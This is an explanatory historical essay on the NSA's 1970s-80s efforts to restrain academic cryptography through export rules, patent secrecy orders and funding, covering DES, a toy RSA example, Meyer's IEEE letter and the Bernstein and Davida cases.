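# The 1970s and 1980s dispute over restricting open cryptography research, and its use as a precedent for AI

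## Codes, eavesdropping and the law before 1977

Cryptography is making codes that keep messages secret or prove who sent them, and cryptanalysis is breaking such codes. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work in both. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) did most of it. When university mathematicians and computer scientists began to publish on the subject in the mid-1970s, NSA officials feared that the papers would help foreign governments. For about six years they looked for a way to restrain publication, through arms export law, patent secrecy, research grants and a draft bill. In 1981 the agency settled for a voluntary system in which authors could send it their manuscripts for review before publication. People who argue about restricting artificial intelligence research now cite the episode as a precedent.

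### Two jobs in one agency

The NSA had two functions, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). It intercepted and deciphered other governments' messages, which is called signals intelligence (SIGINT), and it protected America's own secret messages, which is called communications security (COMSEC). Boak (1979), a COMSEC official, told colleagues in *COMSEC/SIGINT Relations* that communications security was most easily described as countering signals intelligence. He put the COMSEC staff at about 1,800. They shared computers with the SIGINT staff, took on more and more SIGINT specialists, and used the NSA itself as a model of a sufficiently good enemy.

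A case from the Vietnam War shows the two activities meeting. It comes from Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a volume of classified lectures for newcomers to the agency. By late 1966 only about half of the reconnaissance drones that the Americans sent over North Vietnam were coming back. Investigators traced the trouble to a voice link between two air bases, over which staff discussed the drones' routes and times days in advance, with only a weak code for protection. They suspected that the North Vietnamese were reading enough of it to place their anti-aircraft weapons. The Americans put strong cipher machines on the link, and from the next day the loss rate dropped dramatically. (It rose again some months later, and the team found that the aircraft's call signs were giving them away.)

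The defender had noticed a weakness and fixed it easily, and whoever had been listening lost a valuable source overnight. The NSA put much of its effort into listening to others, and it feared that open research would cause losses of this kind.

The NSA both protected American communications and intercepted foreign ones. Publishing a good cipher could help with the first job but make the second harder, because a foreign ministry could read the journal as soon as an American bank could.

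### The near-monopoly and the end of it

For two decades the agency could tolerate this conflict because hardly anyone else in the country was working on the subject. Boak dated its near-monopoly from the early 1950s to about 1970. Companies sold few cipher machines in those years, and most of the makers were abroad, particularly in Switzerland. The market stayed small because governments increasingly designed their own systems. The open literature was also sparse, especially on the more sophisticated ways of breaking codes.

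In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the official NSA historian Johnson (1998) dates modern public cryptography to 1948, when Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published the paper that founded information theory. Johnson treats the field as a recognised academic pursuit from then on, which seems generous given how little Boak found in print two decades later. But Johnson also grants that public cryptography had no market then, and things changed when a market arrived.

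Horst Feistel at IBM had designed a cipher called Lucifer, but the company had no immediate use for it. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure the transactions of a cash dispenser, and Feistel sent Lucifer. IBM then set up a group under Walter Tuchman to develop encryption for banks. Meanwhile, Ruth Davis of the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian body that set standards for federal computers, had concluded that the US government needed a common cipher for its own computer traffic.

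Boak adds some of the pressures behind this. Computer fraud had begun to cost banks substantial sums. The Privacy Act of 1974 obliged federal departments to protect the information they held on citizens, much of it in computers that increasingly exchanged data. A few American firms also began to compete with the Swiss, selling cipher machines to oil companies and to governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East. The NSA presumably hoped to read some of those governments' messages.

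As late as 1981, however, Boak reported no rush to buy encryption equipment in quantity, and he suspected that customers felt less threatened than the experts had predicted. People in the field did seem to agree that banks might one day use a lot of it, especially for electronic money transfers, where fraud had already proved costly.

The Bureau of Standards asked the NSA for help with its cipher, and the agency had to decide whether eavesdropping or protecting communications mattered more. Johnson describes the decision to take part as far from unanimous. A competent public standard might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose communications the agency wanted to intercept. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and defence companies. Frank Rowlett,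 an Army codebreaker in the Second World War, had argued since the war that securing one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's. His view partly prevailed. The agency helped IBM strengthen its cipher but also pressed for a shorter key, which started a separate public quarrel. The Bureau adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The case for spreading good cryptography went beyond preventing bank fraud. Wallerstein raised the possibility that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with the data American business depended on. Strong encryption in private hands would defend against this, so too much secrecy about cryptography could itself damage national security. Boak noted that in 1981 most military voice communications, and almost all those of the civilian government, were still unprotected. The NSA's devices were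 expensive and slow to arrive. Some of his colleagues thought that cheap commercial equipment, even if weaker, would leave the country better off, since an opponent could otherwise go on listening at almost no cost.

### Public-key cryptography

The DES was a traditional cipher, in which sender and receiver must hold the same secret key before they can communicate. Making such keys and delivering them safely kept a whole division of the NSA busy. An army can organise couriers, but two companies that have never dealt with each other, or thousands of strangers on a computer network, cannot easily do so.

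In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round the problem in "New Directions in Cryptography". They proposed giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, as Bomgardner explains in *Non-Secret Encryption*. The paper also gave a method for two strangers to agree on a shared secret over an open line. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced RSA, a practical scheme for encrypting messages with a published key, named after their initials.

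A toy version of RSA needs only school arithmetic. The person who wants to receive messages chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 2 × 10 = 20. She then chooses two exponents whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, such as 3 and 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 and the two primes secret.

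Someone now wants to send her the message 4. He looks up her public numbers, raises 4 to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4³ = 64 = 1 × 33 + 31

So he sends 31. She raises what she receives to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder after division by 33:

31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 = 833,715,579 × 33 + 4

The remainder is 4, the original message. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 3 × 7 = 21. A theorem that goes back to Leonhard Euler guarantees that, for these primes, the 21st power of any number below 33 leaves that number as the remainder when divided by 33.

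An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31. He could work out the private exponent, 7, with the number 20, which he could calculate from the two primes that multiply to 33. Anyone can find those primes. The real scheme uses primes of a hundred digits or more. Multiplying two of them is quick, but nobody had published a practical way to recover them from the product.

The same numbers can also produce a signature. The owner of the private exponent computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and sends 16 along with the message 4. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the message. With numbers of realistic size, only the holder of the private exponent could have produced the signature.

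That is the whole method, apart from the size of the numbers and some care in choosing them, and it fits on a page. A customs officer can stop a cipher machine at the border, but a written description of RSA gives a foreign government most of what it would need, since any competent programmer can turn it into a working cipher. Boak told his readers that American firms selling equipment were not the agency's biggest problem, partly because controls on equipment already existed and partly because industry had little interest in publishing how to break codes. He described academic publication as the issue that "continues to fester".

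James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had secretly worked out the same ideas as Diffie and Hellman in the early 1970s. GCHQ did not admit this until 1997. The Americans knew of the work and regarded the technique as classified. Bomgardner quotes an NSA memorandum of October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth, after reading the Stanford work, concluded that the method was no longer secret. Diffie and Hellman had not leaked anything, because they had discovered the method independently.

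Not all of the agency's experts saw how much the invention would matter, either. Boak, writing nearly five years after the Stanford paper, listed its drawbacks. A sender could not decrypt his own message to check it, the keys had to be very long, and a single garbled character ruined the whole message. Without some further check, anyone could also send a message while posing as somebody else. Boak was not ready to call the invention the wave of the future, but thought it might be of some use for short messages that delivered the keys for ordinary ciphers. Public-key methods now do roughly that job for secure web pages, where, by Bomgardner's account, they underlie billions of banking and commercial transactions. Even with a head start of several years and full-time specialists, the NSA found it hard to tell which published ideas would turn out to be important.

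### What the agency feared

Wallerstein described three harms that worried the U.S. government. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA would have difficulty breaking, or learn that the codes they already used were weak. Open research might also expose the United States' own codes.

New cipher designs could most obviously help foreign governments strengthen their codes, but papers on cryptanalysis could also harm the NSA's eavesdropping. Suppose a government relies on a cipher that the NSA has secretly broken. If a professor independently finds the same weakness and publishes it, that government learns that it needs to change its system, and the NSA loses the source, even though the professor knew nothing about it. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from 1977, came close to saying this in a public speech in January 1979, which Johnson quotes. Inman said it should be obvious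 that the agency would not still be in the signals intelligence business if it never broke any codes.

American codes were also exposed because the machines were old. According to Wallerstein, some encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from not long after the Second World War, and the NSA was then working on codes meant to last through 2030. Boak gave the example of the KL-7, a cipher machine designed in 1948. The government fielded some 25,000 of them starting in 1954. The NSA planned to keep the machine in use until 1983 and expected its last message to stay secure for five to ten years after that. A system used for that long has to withstand decades of mathematical advances by others. The government also tended to keep old machines in use by gradually modifying them, so a paper on the design of newer equipment could shorten the useful life of equipment already in the field.

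Boak did not give these fears equal weight in his 1981 lectures. He described an agency consensus that unrestrained academic work could do harm. The principal reason, he said, was that if first-class American mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers probed deeply into the subject, especially cryptanalysis, they were likely to educate the countries on which the NSA was eavesdropping, and those countries might respond with better codes. He thought it "less likely, but possible" that academics would publish techniques that put American systems in jeopardy. His ranking is more believable than a public statement would be, because he was writing for insiders and worked on the protective side, where one would expect people to worry about American codes first.

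The Soviet Union dominated public discussion of national security, but there is good reason to think the NSA expected to lose more intelligence from other countries. In a lecture on whether to classify American cipher equipment, Boak warned against imagining the Soviet Union as the only target. He said some kinds of information would be of little use to the Soviets, because their cryptography was already so sophisticated, but "of extreme value to other countries". Boak was talking about equipment, but others at the agency applied the point to academic papers. Johnson records that when Inman asked senior staff for options on public cryptography, a part of the agency known as G Group wanted to do nothing. It argued that any public discussion would make governments think about the security of their codes and buy better devices, and it saw the greatest danger in the Third World. Robert Kibler,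 an NSA mathematician whose 1979 article Bomgardner quotes, thought public-key methods might end up in products more secure than many of those then on sale. He expected the most certain difficulty to be the "education of the world at large".

If G Group was right that attention did the damage, a public fight to suppress a paper could do more harm than the paper itself.

So the harm that ranked first was gradual and spread over many countries of middling skill, whose messages would become harder to read each year. Such a loss is almost invisible outside the agency, and hard for the agency to prove to anyone else. Boak explained that when people asked whether the NSA could break the DES, he would not answer, because either answer would tell opponents something about the limits of the agency's power. The whole case for restraint had the same difficulty, because the NSA could not show that a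 particular paper would lose the country a source without revealing the source.

It is also unclear how alarmed the agency was. Answering questions after his talk, which the agency's internal magazine printed in April 1979, Boak said that he was "not overly concerned" and that some colleagues may have overreacted. More sophisticated public knowledge would make the eavesdroppers' job harder, and they would need more people and money to maintain their success. But he saw a consensus that they could manage. This was much milder than Inman's warning of serious dangers in a speech the same year. In the 1981 lectures Boak went further, telling newcomers that officials who wanted things classified were quite capable of claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none. His example was the agency's past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices.

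Boak also conceded to the academics that "crypto-mathematics" was difficult to separate from the rest of mathematics. Mathematicians who study computational complexity, or how much work a problem requires, try to solve problems much like those a good cipher poses. Anyone drafting a rule against publishing on code-breaking would therefore have to specify which theorems it covered.

### The powers available

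The government had four levers that might reach research outside its own walls.

- Classification let it keep secret the information that it owned or controlled, chiefly by binding its own employees and contractors.
- The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) put cryptographic equipment on a list of munitions and required a licence to export it or the technical data about it.
- Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office could order an inventor not to disclose an invention, on pain of a fine and prison.
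- Federal agencies paid for most academic research on cryptography, so officials could in principle decide what to fund and attach conditions to the money.

None of these fitted a professor publishing research in a journal. Diffie and Hellman had signed no secrecy agreement with the NSA, had not exported a machine in the ordinary sense, and did not need a patent to publish. Any order blocking a paper's publication would also raise a First Amendment problem, because American courts presume that prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication, is unconstitutional.

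Boak called the government's leverage "rather limited". The nearest model was the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside the government. Boak said the NSA had made half-hearted attempts to argue that cryptography deserved similar treatment. The public did not see cryptography as comparably dangerous, and he complained that even in the nuclear field, academics had sanctioned publications on how to build an atomic bomb. Research funding seemed to offer better leverage, since the National Science Foundation and two research arms of the Defense Department supplied most of it. But the officials who ran those grants came largely from universities and sympathised with worries about academic freedom. Boak expected the long-run outcome to depend less on laws or money than on the goodwill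 of influential academics.

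## The 1977 letter warning that publication could break arms export law

In July 1977 Joseph A. Meyer wrote to E. K. Gannett, staff secretary of the publications board at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The IEEE had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. Meyer said he had noticed IEEE groups "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption and cryptology", and pointed out that ITAR, the arms export regulations, covered that field.

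Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford University's magazine, calls Meyer's letter shrill. Meyer wrote that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution under the laws against arms trafficking, passing on atomic secrets and disclosing classified information. He did not name Hellman but listed the issues of two IEEE periodicals that had published Hellman's articles. He ended by saying that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect".

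The IEEE was about to hold a symposium on information theory at Cornell University, where Hellman's group planned to present new work. According to Johnson, Meyer argued that many of the papers would need government approval before publication.

Gannett circulated the letter within the IEEE's Information Theory Group without comment, and copies soon reached the press. Meyer had signed it as an ordinary member and, according to Wallerstein, gave only his home address. But Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata of *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. This made the letter look like a threat from an intelligence agency rather than one engineer's worry about his society's legal position.

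*Scientific American* wrote about RSA in August 1977, and its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope to MIT. They received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs, who cites Steven Levy's book *Crypto*. On Meyer's reading of the law, this was arguably worse than a conference, because anyone could write in, presumably including people abroad, and the inventors would be mailing them the design of a cipher.

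### Stanford's advice and the Cornell symposium

When Hellman saw the letter, he realised that further publication might put him and his students in legal danger. He wrote a memo to John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, and began by conceding that tight control of cryptography had served the Allies very well in the Second World War, because they could use secret discoveries to improve their own ciphers while denying them to the Axis. But he argued that businesses in the 1970s needed cryptography, which they had not in the 1940s. He also thought computers made it possible, though unlikely, for the country to drift by accident into police-state surveillance. In his view, weak commercial cryptography was also an internal threat to national security.

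Hellman told Schwartz that he had already tried not to interfere with the NSA's work. The agency's staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. Their refusal is understandable, since a list of sensitive topics would have been a fair guide to what the agency could and could not break, but it left a researcher who was willing to cooperate with no way to do so.

Schwartz replied within days. He found two sets of rules on secret information, an executive order on classification and the Atomic Energy Act, but neither seemed to cover unclassified research on cryptography. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the statute behind ITAR, could apply. Read broadly, it could treat presenting an algorithm in public as exporting arms, though it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz concluded that Hellman and his students could legally go on publishing,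 but noted that "at least one contrary view" existed, meaning Meyer's.

Hellman later recalled Schwartz telling him informally that Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted, but that if he lost, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman thought the penalty was about five years. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he also remembers Schwartz saying that applying ITAR to cryptography research would be unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle the matter.

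The symposium was to begin three days after Schwartz gave his opinion. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, would normally have presented their own research. Schwartz advised against it because they were not Stanford employees, so the university might have trouble justifying their legal bills, and because a long court case would harm a student finishing a doctorate more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to give the papers anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman gave the papers for them.

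Nobody tried to stop the session, and *Science* observed that the work had plainly circulated widely already. But Browne (1977) reported in the *New York Times* that participants said the letter had cast a pall over the meeting and that several postdoctoral students had decided not to present their papers. He may have meant Merkle and Pohlig, who were still working on their doctorates. Hellman told him that a student could hardly look for a job while facing three years of litigation.

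Meyer's letter stopped two young men from presenting their work, but the audience still heard all of their results. The letter also brought the subject far more attention than a session on information theory would normally get. A senior intelligence official told Browne that the Stanford and MIT work could let foreign powers build virtually impenetrable military command systems. Any foreign government that had missed the technical papers could now read that in a newspaper. The NSA's G Group worried about this kind of publicity.

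### Whether Meyer acted for the NSA

Shapley believed that the NSA was covertly passing its official view to academics through an employee it could disown. The agency's spokesman, Norman Boardman, denied that it had directed any employee to pressure Hellman or the others, but he did not say that Meyer was wrong about the law.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence carried out the fullest investigation. Late in 1977 its staff began a classified study of this and other complaints about the NSA. They interviewed people from the agency, the IEEE, IBM and several government departments, and reviewed more than 200 pages of documents. In April 1978 the committee released an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*. It concluded that Meyer alone had initiated the letter, that he had written it as an IEEE member, and that no NSA official had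 prompted him.

Later official accounts agree that Meyer acted on his own. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial. Johnson also writes that Meyer took matters into his own hands, and he had little need to protect the NSA's public image because his history of the agency was top secret when he wrote it.

But Johnson's account suggests that the committee's wording was generous. He writes that NSA staff had "hunted diligently" for a way to stop cryptography from going public, and that using ITAR against academic papers was one of several ideas they considered. Meyer was the one pushing that idea inside the agency. He may well have written to the IEEE without anyone's permission, but he had not come to the subject as a private engineer.

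In April 2021 the NSA released a document discussing the letter, which Young (2021), in *NSA Releases Ex-Top Secret Umbra Joseph Meyer Letter to IEEE 1997*, announced as the agency's answer to a 2009 freedom of information request. Patti (2021), in *Clarification*, used its footnotes and other declassified papers to identify it as "NSA Comes Out of the Closet", an article from the spring 1996 issue of the agency's internal journal. Johnson's footnotes show that he had already relied on this article for his account of the letter, so the release doesn't independently confirm that account. A reader commenting under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) noted that the NSA had deleted all the passages with the highest classification marking.

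A source at the National Science Foundation told Browne that people known to work for the NSA had sent scientists several similarly threatening letters. The source also described private conversations in which NSA people threatened to have grants cut off. The Senate committee, however, found no direct or indirect harassment of scientists in the field. Browne's source was anonymous and worked for an agency that was resisting the NSA's attempts to influence its grants, and Browne does not quote any of the other letters.

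The Senate's finding is probably right, at least in the narrow sense that nobody ordered Meyer to write the letter. But this made little difference to the researchers. They could not tell in October 1977 whether he spoke for his employer, and if his reading of the law was correct, a prosecutor could use it no matter who had first proposed it. An official warning might have been easier to deal with, because Stanford could have asked the NSA to justify it or gone to court. The committee came close to admitting this when it cleared the agency but found that vague federal rules created an uncertainty that was bad for creative scholarly work. It asked Congress to clarify the government's role.

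### How a lecture could count as an export

Meyer's argument relied on ITAR's licence rule, which covered "technical data" as well as the equipment on its Munitions List, because stopping a weapon at the border would achieve very little if its blueprints could still leave the country.

The State Department, which administered ITAR, tried to rewrite the regulations in the early 1980s, and lawyers at the Justice Department reviewed its drafts. The drafts came after Meyer's letter, so their wording was not in force in 1977, but they show how broadly officials were prepared to define the terms. Technical data included unclassified information directly related to the design, production or operation of an item on the list. In the draft that they reviewed in 1981, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), a person could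 export such data in four ways:

- by sending or taking it out of the United States
- by disclosing it to a foreigner abroad
- by disclosing it to a foreigner inside the United States, if it concerned significant military equipment
- by disclosing any other technical data to a foreigner inside the United States, while knowing or having reason to know that the data would be disclosed abroad

Someone who merely travelled abroad with the knowledge in his head had exported nothing.

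By this argument, presenting a paper on how to construct a cipher at the international symposium at Cornell would export arms data. Cipher machines were on the Munitions List, and such a paper is directly related to their design, so it contains technical data. The speaker would have reason to know that foreigners in the audience would go home and talk about what they heard. Publishing the paper would be an even clearer case of export, because the IEEE mailed its journals to subscribers abroad, including some in the Soviet Union.

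Exemptions weakened this considerably, but not completely. Johnson notes that the law already made an exception for published, publicly available information. The 1981 draft likewise exempted information available from newsstands, bookshops and libraries, as well as general mathematics that could not reasonably be expected to have a direct use in weapons. A professor could therefore send a library copy of an old paper anywhere. But a new result is not yet in a library when its author first presents it, which is when an agency would want to stop it. The exemption for mathematics did not clearly help either. It would presumably cover a paper on why large numbers are hard to factor, but it might not cover the RSA paper, whose purpose was to turn that difficulty into a cipher.

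### The Justice Department's objections

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows. On 11 May 1978, a month after the Senate committee released its summary, the office sent an opinion to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on publishing cryptographic ideas and lacked meaningful safeguards.

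This effectively rejected Meyer's theory, ten months after he had put it to the IEEE. But the opinion was advice, and it did not bind a court or repeal the regulation. It also dealt only with research that private scientists had done without government supervision or support. The most prominent researchers in the field were outside the group it most clearly protected, because Hellman had a grant from the National Science Foundation, and the Foundation and the Office of Naval Research had jointly funded Ronald Rivest's work on RSA.

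The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the same rules in 1978 in *United States v. Edler Industries*. The company and its head, Vernon Edler, had appealed against their convictions for exporting technical data about items on the Munitions List without a licence. They argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protected the information, some of which was already available in the United States. The judges upheld the government's power to control technical data, but read the rule as covering only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the list. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

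Under that reading, the rule fits a company that helps a foreign customer build a weapon much better than it fits an academic paper. Hellman did not know most of his readers, and he intended his ciphers to protect commercial data. A determined prosecutor could have replied that ciphers are themselves on the list, so a paper on how to make one relates to a specific item about as directly as possible. The court did not have to address that argument because nobody in the case had published in a journal.

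The Justice Department gave its own interpretation of *Edler* in 1981, when the State Department asked for comments on its draft rules. The Office of Legal Counsel thought the government could constitutionally require a licence from firms that helped foreign enterprises acquire sensitive technology. But the draft would also cover people whom the office thought the Constitution protected, such as a university lecturer who passed on unclassified technical information or an American engineer who discussed theoretical questions with foreign friends at home. Neither had any part in what a foreign government might later do. The office thought that a belief that some listener might take the information abroad and use it to make arms did not justify requiring a licence, except in special circumstances such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

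That exception matters because an NSA official could sincerely have claimed that a particular paper fell within it, and would then have had to show why without revealing a source.

A second opinion that July, the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, concerned similar rules that the Commerce Department had drafted. According to its headnotes, a licensing system was likely to be upheld only if it was limited to exports likely to cause grave harm under the test from the Pentagon Papers case. In that 1971 case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government could lawfully reach a far broader range of conduct if it gave up licences and punished people afterwards instead. Much of the weakness in Meyer's theory came from the requirement to get permission first. Congress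 could have tried to write a law that punished harmful disclosures after the event, but such a law could not have kept a cipher secret once its author had published it.

The State Department was slow to take the advice. By 1984 it had a new draft, which the Office of Legal Counsel called an improvement. But the definition of export was on its face broader, covering any disclosure of technical data to a foreigner, in the United States or abroad, unless an exemption applied. One new exemption required the exporter to get written permission from the State Department, which the lawyers pointed out was no different from a licence. They still warned, seven years after Meyer's letter, that part of the scheme raised serious constitutional questions.

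### Why no court ruled on a paper

By 1978, the government had a regulation that might apply to academic papers, but its own lawyers had concluded that using it that way would be unconstitutional. The government had good reasons not to test the rule in court. If it prosecuted a professor and lost, everyone would know that the rule did not apply to research, whereas an untested rule might still worry a cautious author or a university lawyer. The researchers had no official order to challenge, and little reason to seek one, since they had gone ahead at Cornell without trouble.

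The uncertainty lasted into the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. In July 1993 Robinson, the director of the office that handled such requests, wrote to him about a hypothetical further article, saying he should submit it for a ruling if it dealt with any type of algorithm for encrypting data. That October the office classed all five items that Bernstein had sent in as defence articles. They were a paper called "The Snuffle Encryption System", two files of source code (the text of a program as a programmer writes it), a description in English and a set of instructions for programming a computer to use the method.

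The department in charge of the rule had now officially taken almost the same position as Meyer, but did not keep to it. After Bernstein sued, the office wrote that its decision covered only the two files of code, not the paper or the other explanations. The government would not defend applying the rule to an academic paper, so the best chance in sixteen years to test this disappeared.

The remaining argument was about software. In another lawsuit of the period, the government allowed the export of a printed book, *Applied Cryptography*, but insisted on controlling a diskette on the ground that it was a functionally different product. The distinction had some basis, since a reader has to type in a printed program, or scan it and correct the mistakes, while a diskette is ready for use. In Bernstein's case, the government's lawyers similarly maintained that the ideas in source code were not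 their reason for regulating it. But the difference amounts to some hours of clerical work, which would have been little obstacle to the foreign governments that the NSA had in mind in 1977.

In 1996 Judge Patel of the federal district court ruled for Bernstein, holding that requiring a licence for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. She found the exemption for academic material too vague, but not the terms "export" and "technical data". The government then moved non-military encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Bernstein challenged those too and won, and the government appealed. In 1999 Judge Fletcher, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that the new rules were also a prior restraint.

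Her ruling went further than Hellman had needed in 1977, because it protected working programs as well as articles about them. But the opinion lost its force as precedent when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Bernstein's paper, the item closest to what Hellman had presented at Cornell, had dropped out of the dispute before any judge ruled on it.

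## Secrecy orders on private inventions

While government lawyers argued over whether a lecture could count as an export, the NSA had a much clearer power over anyone who tried to patent a cipher. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office could issue a secrecy order forbidding an inventor to disclose his own invention. In April 1978 the NSA used the Act against a professor in Milwaukee and, at about the same time, against engineers who had built a voice scrambler in a garage in Seattle. Both orders were lifted within six months.

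### How a secrecy order works

Under the patent law of the time, an inventor received 17 years of exclusive rights in exchange for a public description of the invention. This description worried the military. A Navy lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's wartime hull paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time. He said a patent application for the same paint was "a book which tells the complete story".

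Congress first let the Patent Office keep inventions secret in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped the wartime condition in 1940, and in 1951 it replaced a series of temporary laws with a permanent one. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), complained that Congress had never explained why the government needed this power in peacetime.

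According to the committee, in 1980 Patent Office examiners with security clearances compared each new application with lists of sensitive subjects from the defence agencies. If a private inventor's application matched, they showed it to the agencies concerned. Once an agency head gave the opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents had to issue a secrecy order. His staff could point out that the invention had already appeared in print, but they could not refuse.

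The order withheld the patent and barred the inventor from publishing or disclosing the invention. If he wilfully did so, he faced a fine of $10,000, two years in prison, or both, and the Commissioner could treat his application as abandoned. An order lasted a year and the agency could renew it, but during a declared national emergency it continued without review. President Truman had declared one in December 1950, and its effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979.

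An agency faced a lower legal standard for imposing secrecy on a private inventor than for classifying its own papers. An executive order let it classify papers only if their disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, while the Invention Secrecy Act required only the agency's opinion that disclosure would be harmful. Defence agencies had also delegated the power to form that opinion to officials well down the ranks.

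An inventor who objected to a secrecy order had to petition for its removal before appealing to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals had reached the Secretary since 1958, and each order ended before he ruled. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified. The Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone for disobeying one, so no judge had considered whether the Act violated the First Amendment.

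### The numbers in 1980

In fiscal 1979, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to the defence agencies, and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings, mostly from the government's own staff and contractors. The other 43 covered applications without markings. Officials called inventors outside the classified world "John Does".

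The number of secrecy orders in force peaked during the Second World War, at 8,293 at the end of 1944. It was 6,149 at the end of 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for about twenty years. When the emergency lapsed, agencies had to decide whether each old order was still necessary and renewed about 3,300.

Most of these orders probably caused little trouble. A defence contractor could still sell a secret invention to the government, often its only intended customer. An outsider with a commercial product was much worse off. The Act gave him a right to compensation, but the committee called that right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Congress had dealt with one through a private bill, and the other ten were still pending, half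 of them in court.

To win damages, an inventor had to show what the invention would have earned, which he could hardly do while the order stopped him from describing it to potential buyers. He could ask for a permit to tell a particular person, but that person first had to become interested in an invention he knew nothing about. The largest settlements the committee described went to companies that were able to wait, such as International Telephone and Telegraph, which received $1 million in 1961 for past claims over a radar invention.

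The NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force by 1980, after cancelling 62 in a single recent year. Six covered cipher inventions from the 1930s. Four of these were by William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, including two he made with Frank Rowlett. Government cryptographers could keep an invention more secure by not applying for a patent. In 1937 an Army board chose to do this for two of Friedman's inventions because it considered them so important.

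An agency could use the Act in this way to protect the work of its own employees, who had already agreed to keep it secret. In 1978 the NSA used it on people who had not agreed to secrecy.

### George Davida's cipher device

George Davida taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. With a National Science Foundation grant, he had designed a stream cipher, which stretches a short secret key into a long string of random-looking digits and combines them with the message one digit at a time.

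A linear feedback shift register is a simple circuit that produces such strings by making each new digit a sum of certain earlier ones. An eavesdropper who can guess part of the message can recover the matching part of the string, then work out the rest by solving linear equations. Adding a non-linear step is a standard way to block this attack. A commenter on Schneier's article identified what appears to be Davida's patent, which combines such a register with a non-linear circuit.

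A foundation that held the university's patents applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, the foundation and one of Davida's graduate students received a secrecy order requested by the NSA. The order contained no explanation of how the device threatened national security or how long it had to stay secret.

Davida told the House committee that he first heard about the order by telephone, while students waiting to see him overheard. The department's secretary may already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had included some of the material in a proposal to the Science Foundation. The order required him to name the people to whom he had sent the report, which meant involving colleagues. He also worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked a document that strangers might already have.

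The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested to the Science Foundation. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and within days it was in newspapers across the country. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice from the Patent Office cancelling the order.

*Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988) reports that the official explanation was a "bureaucratic snafu". In 1980 Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, told the House committee that the order was a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already passed, and that a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. He seems to have meant that the ideas were already public, which fits Davida's account of the technical report. But the record does not show that anyone at the NSA knew about the report when the agency gave way, and the bad publicity would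 have been reason enough for it to do so.

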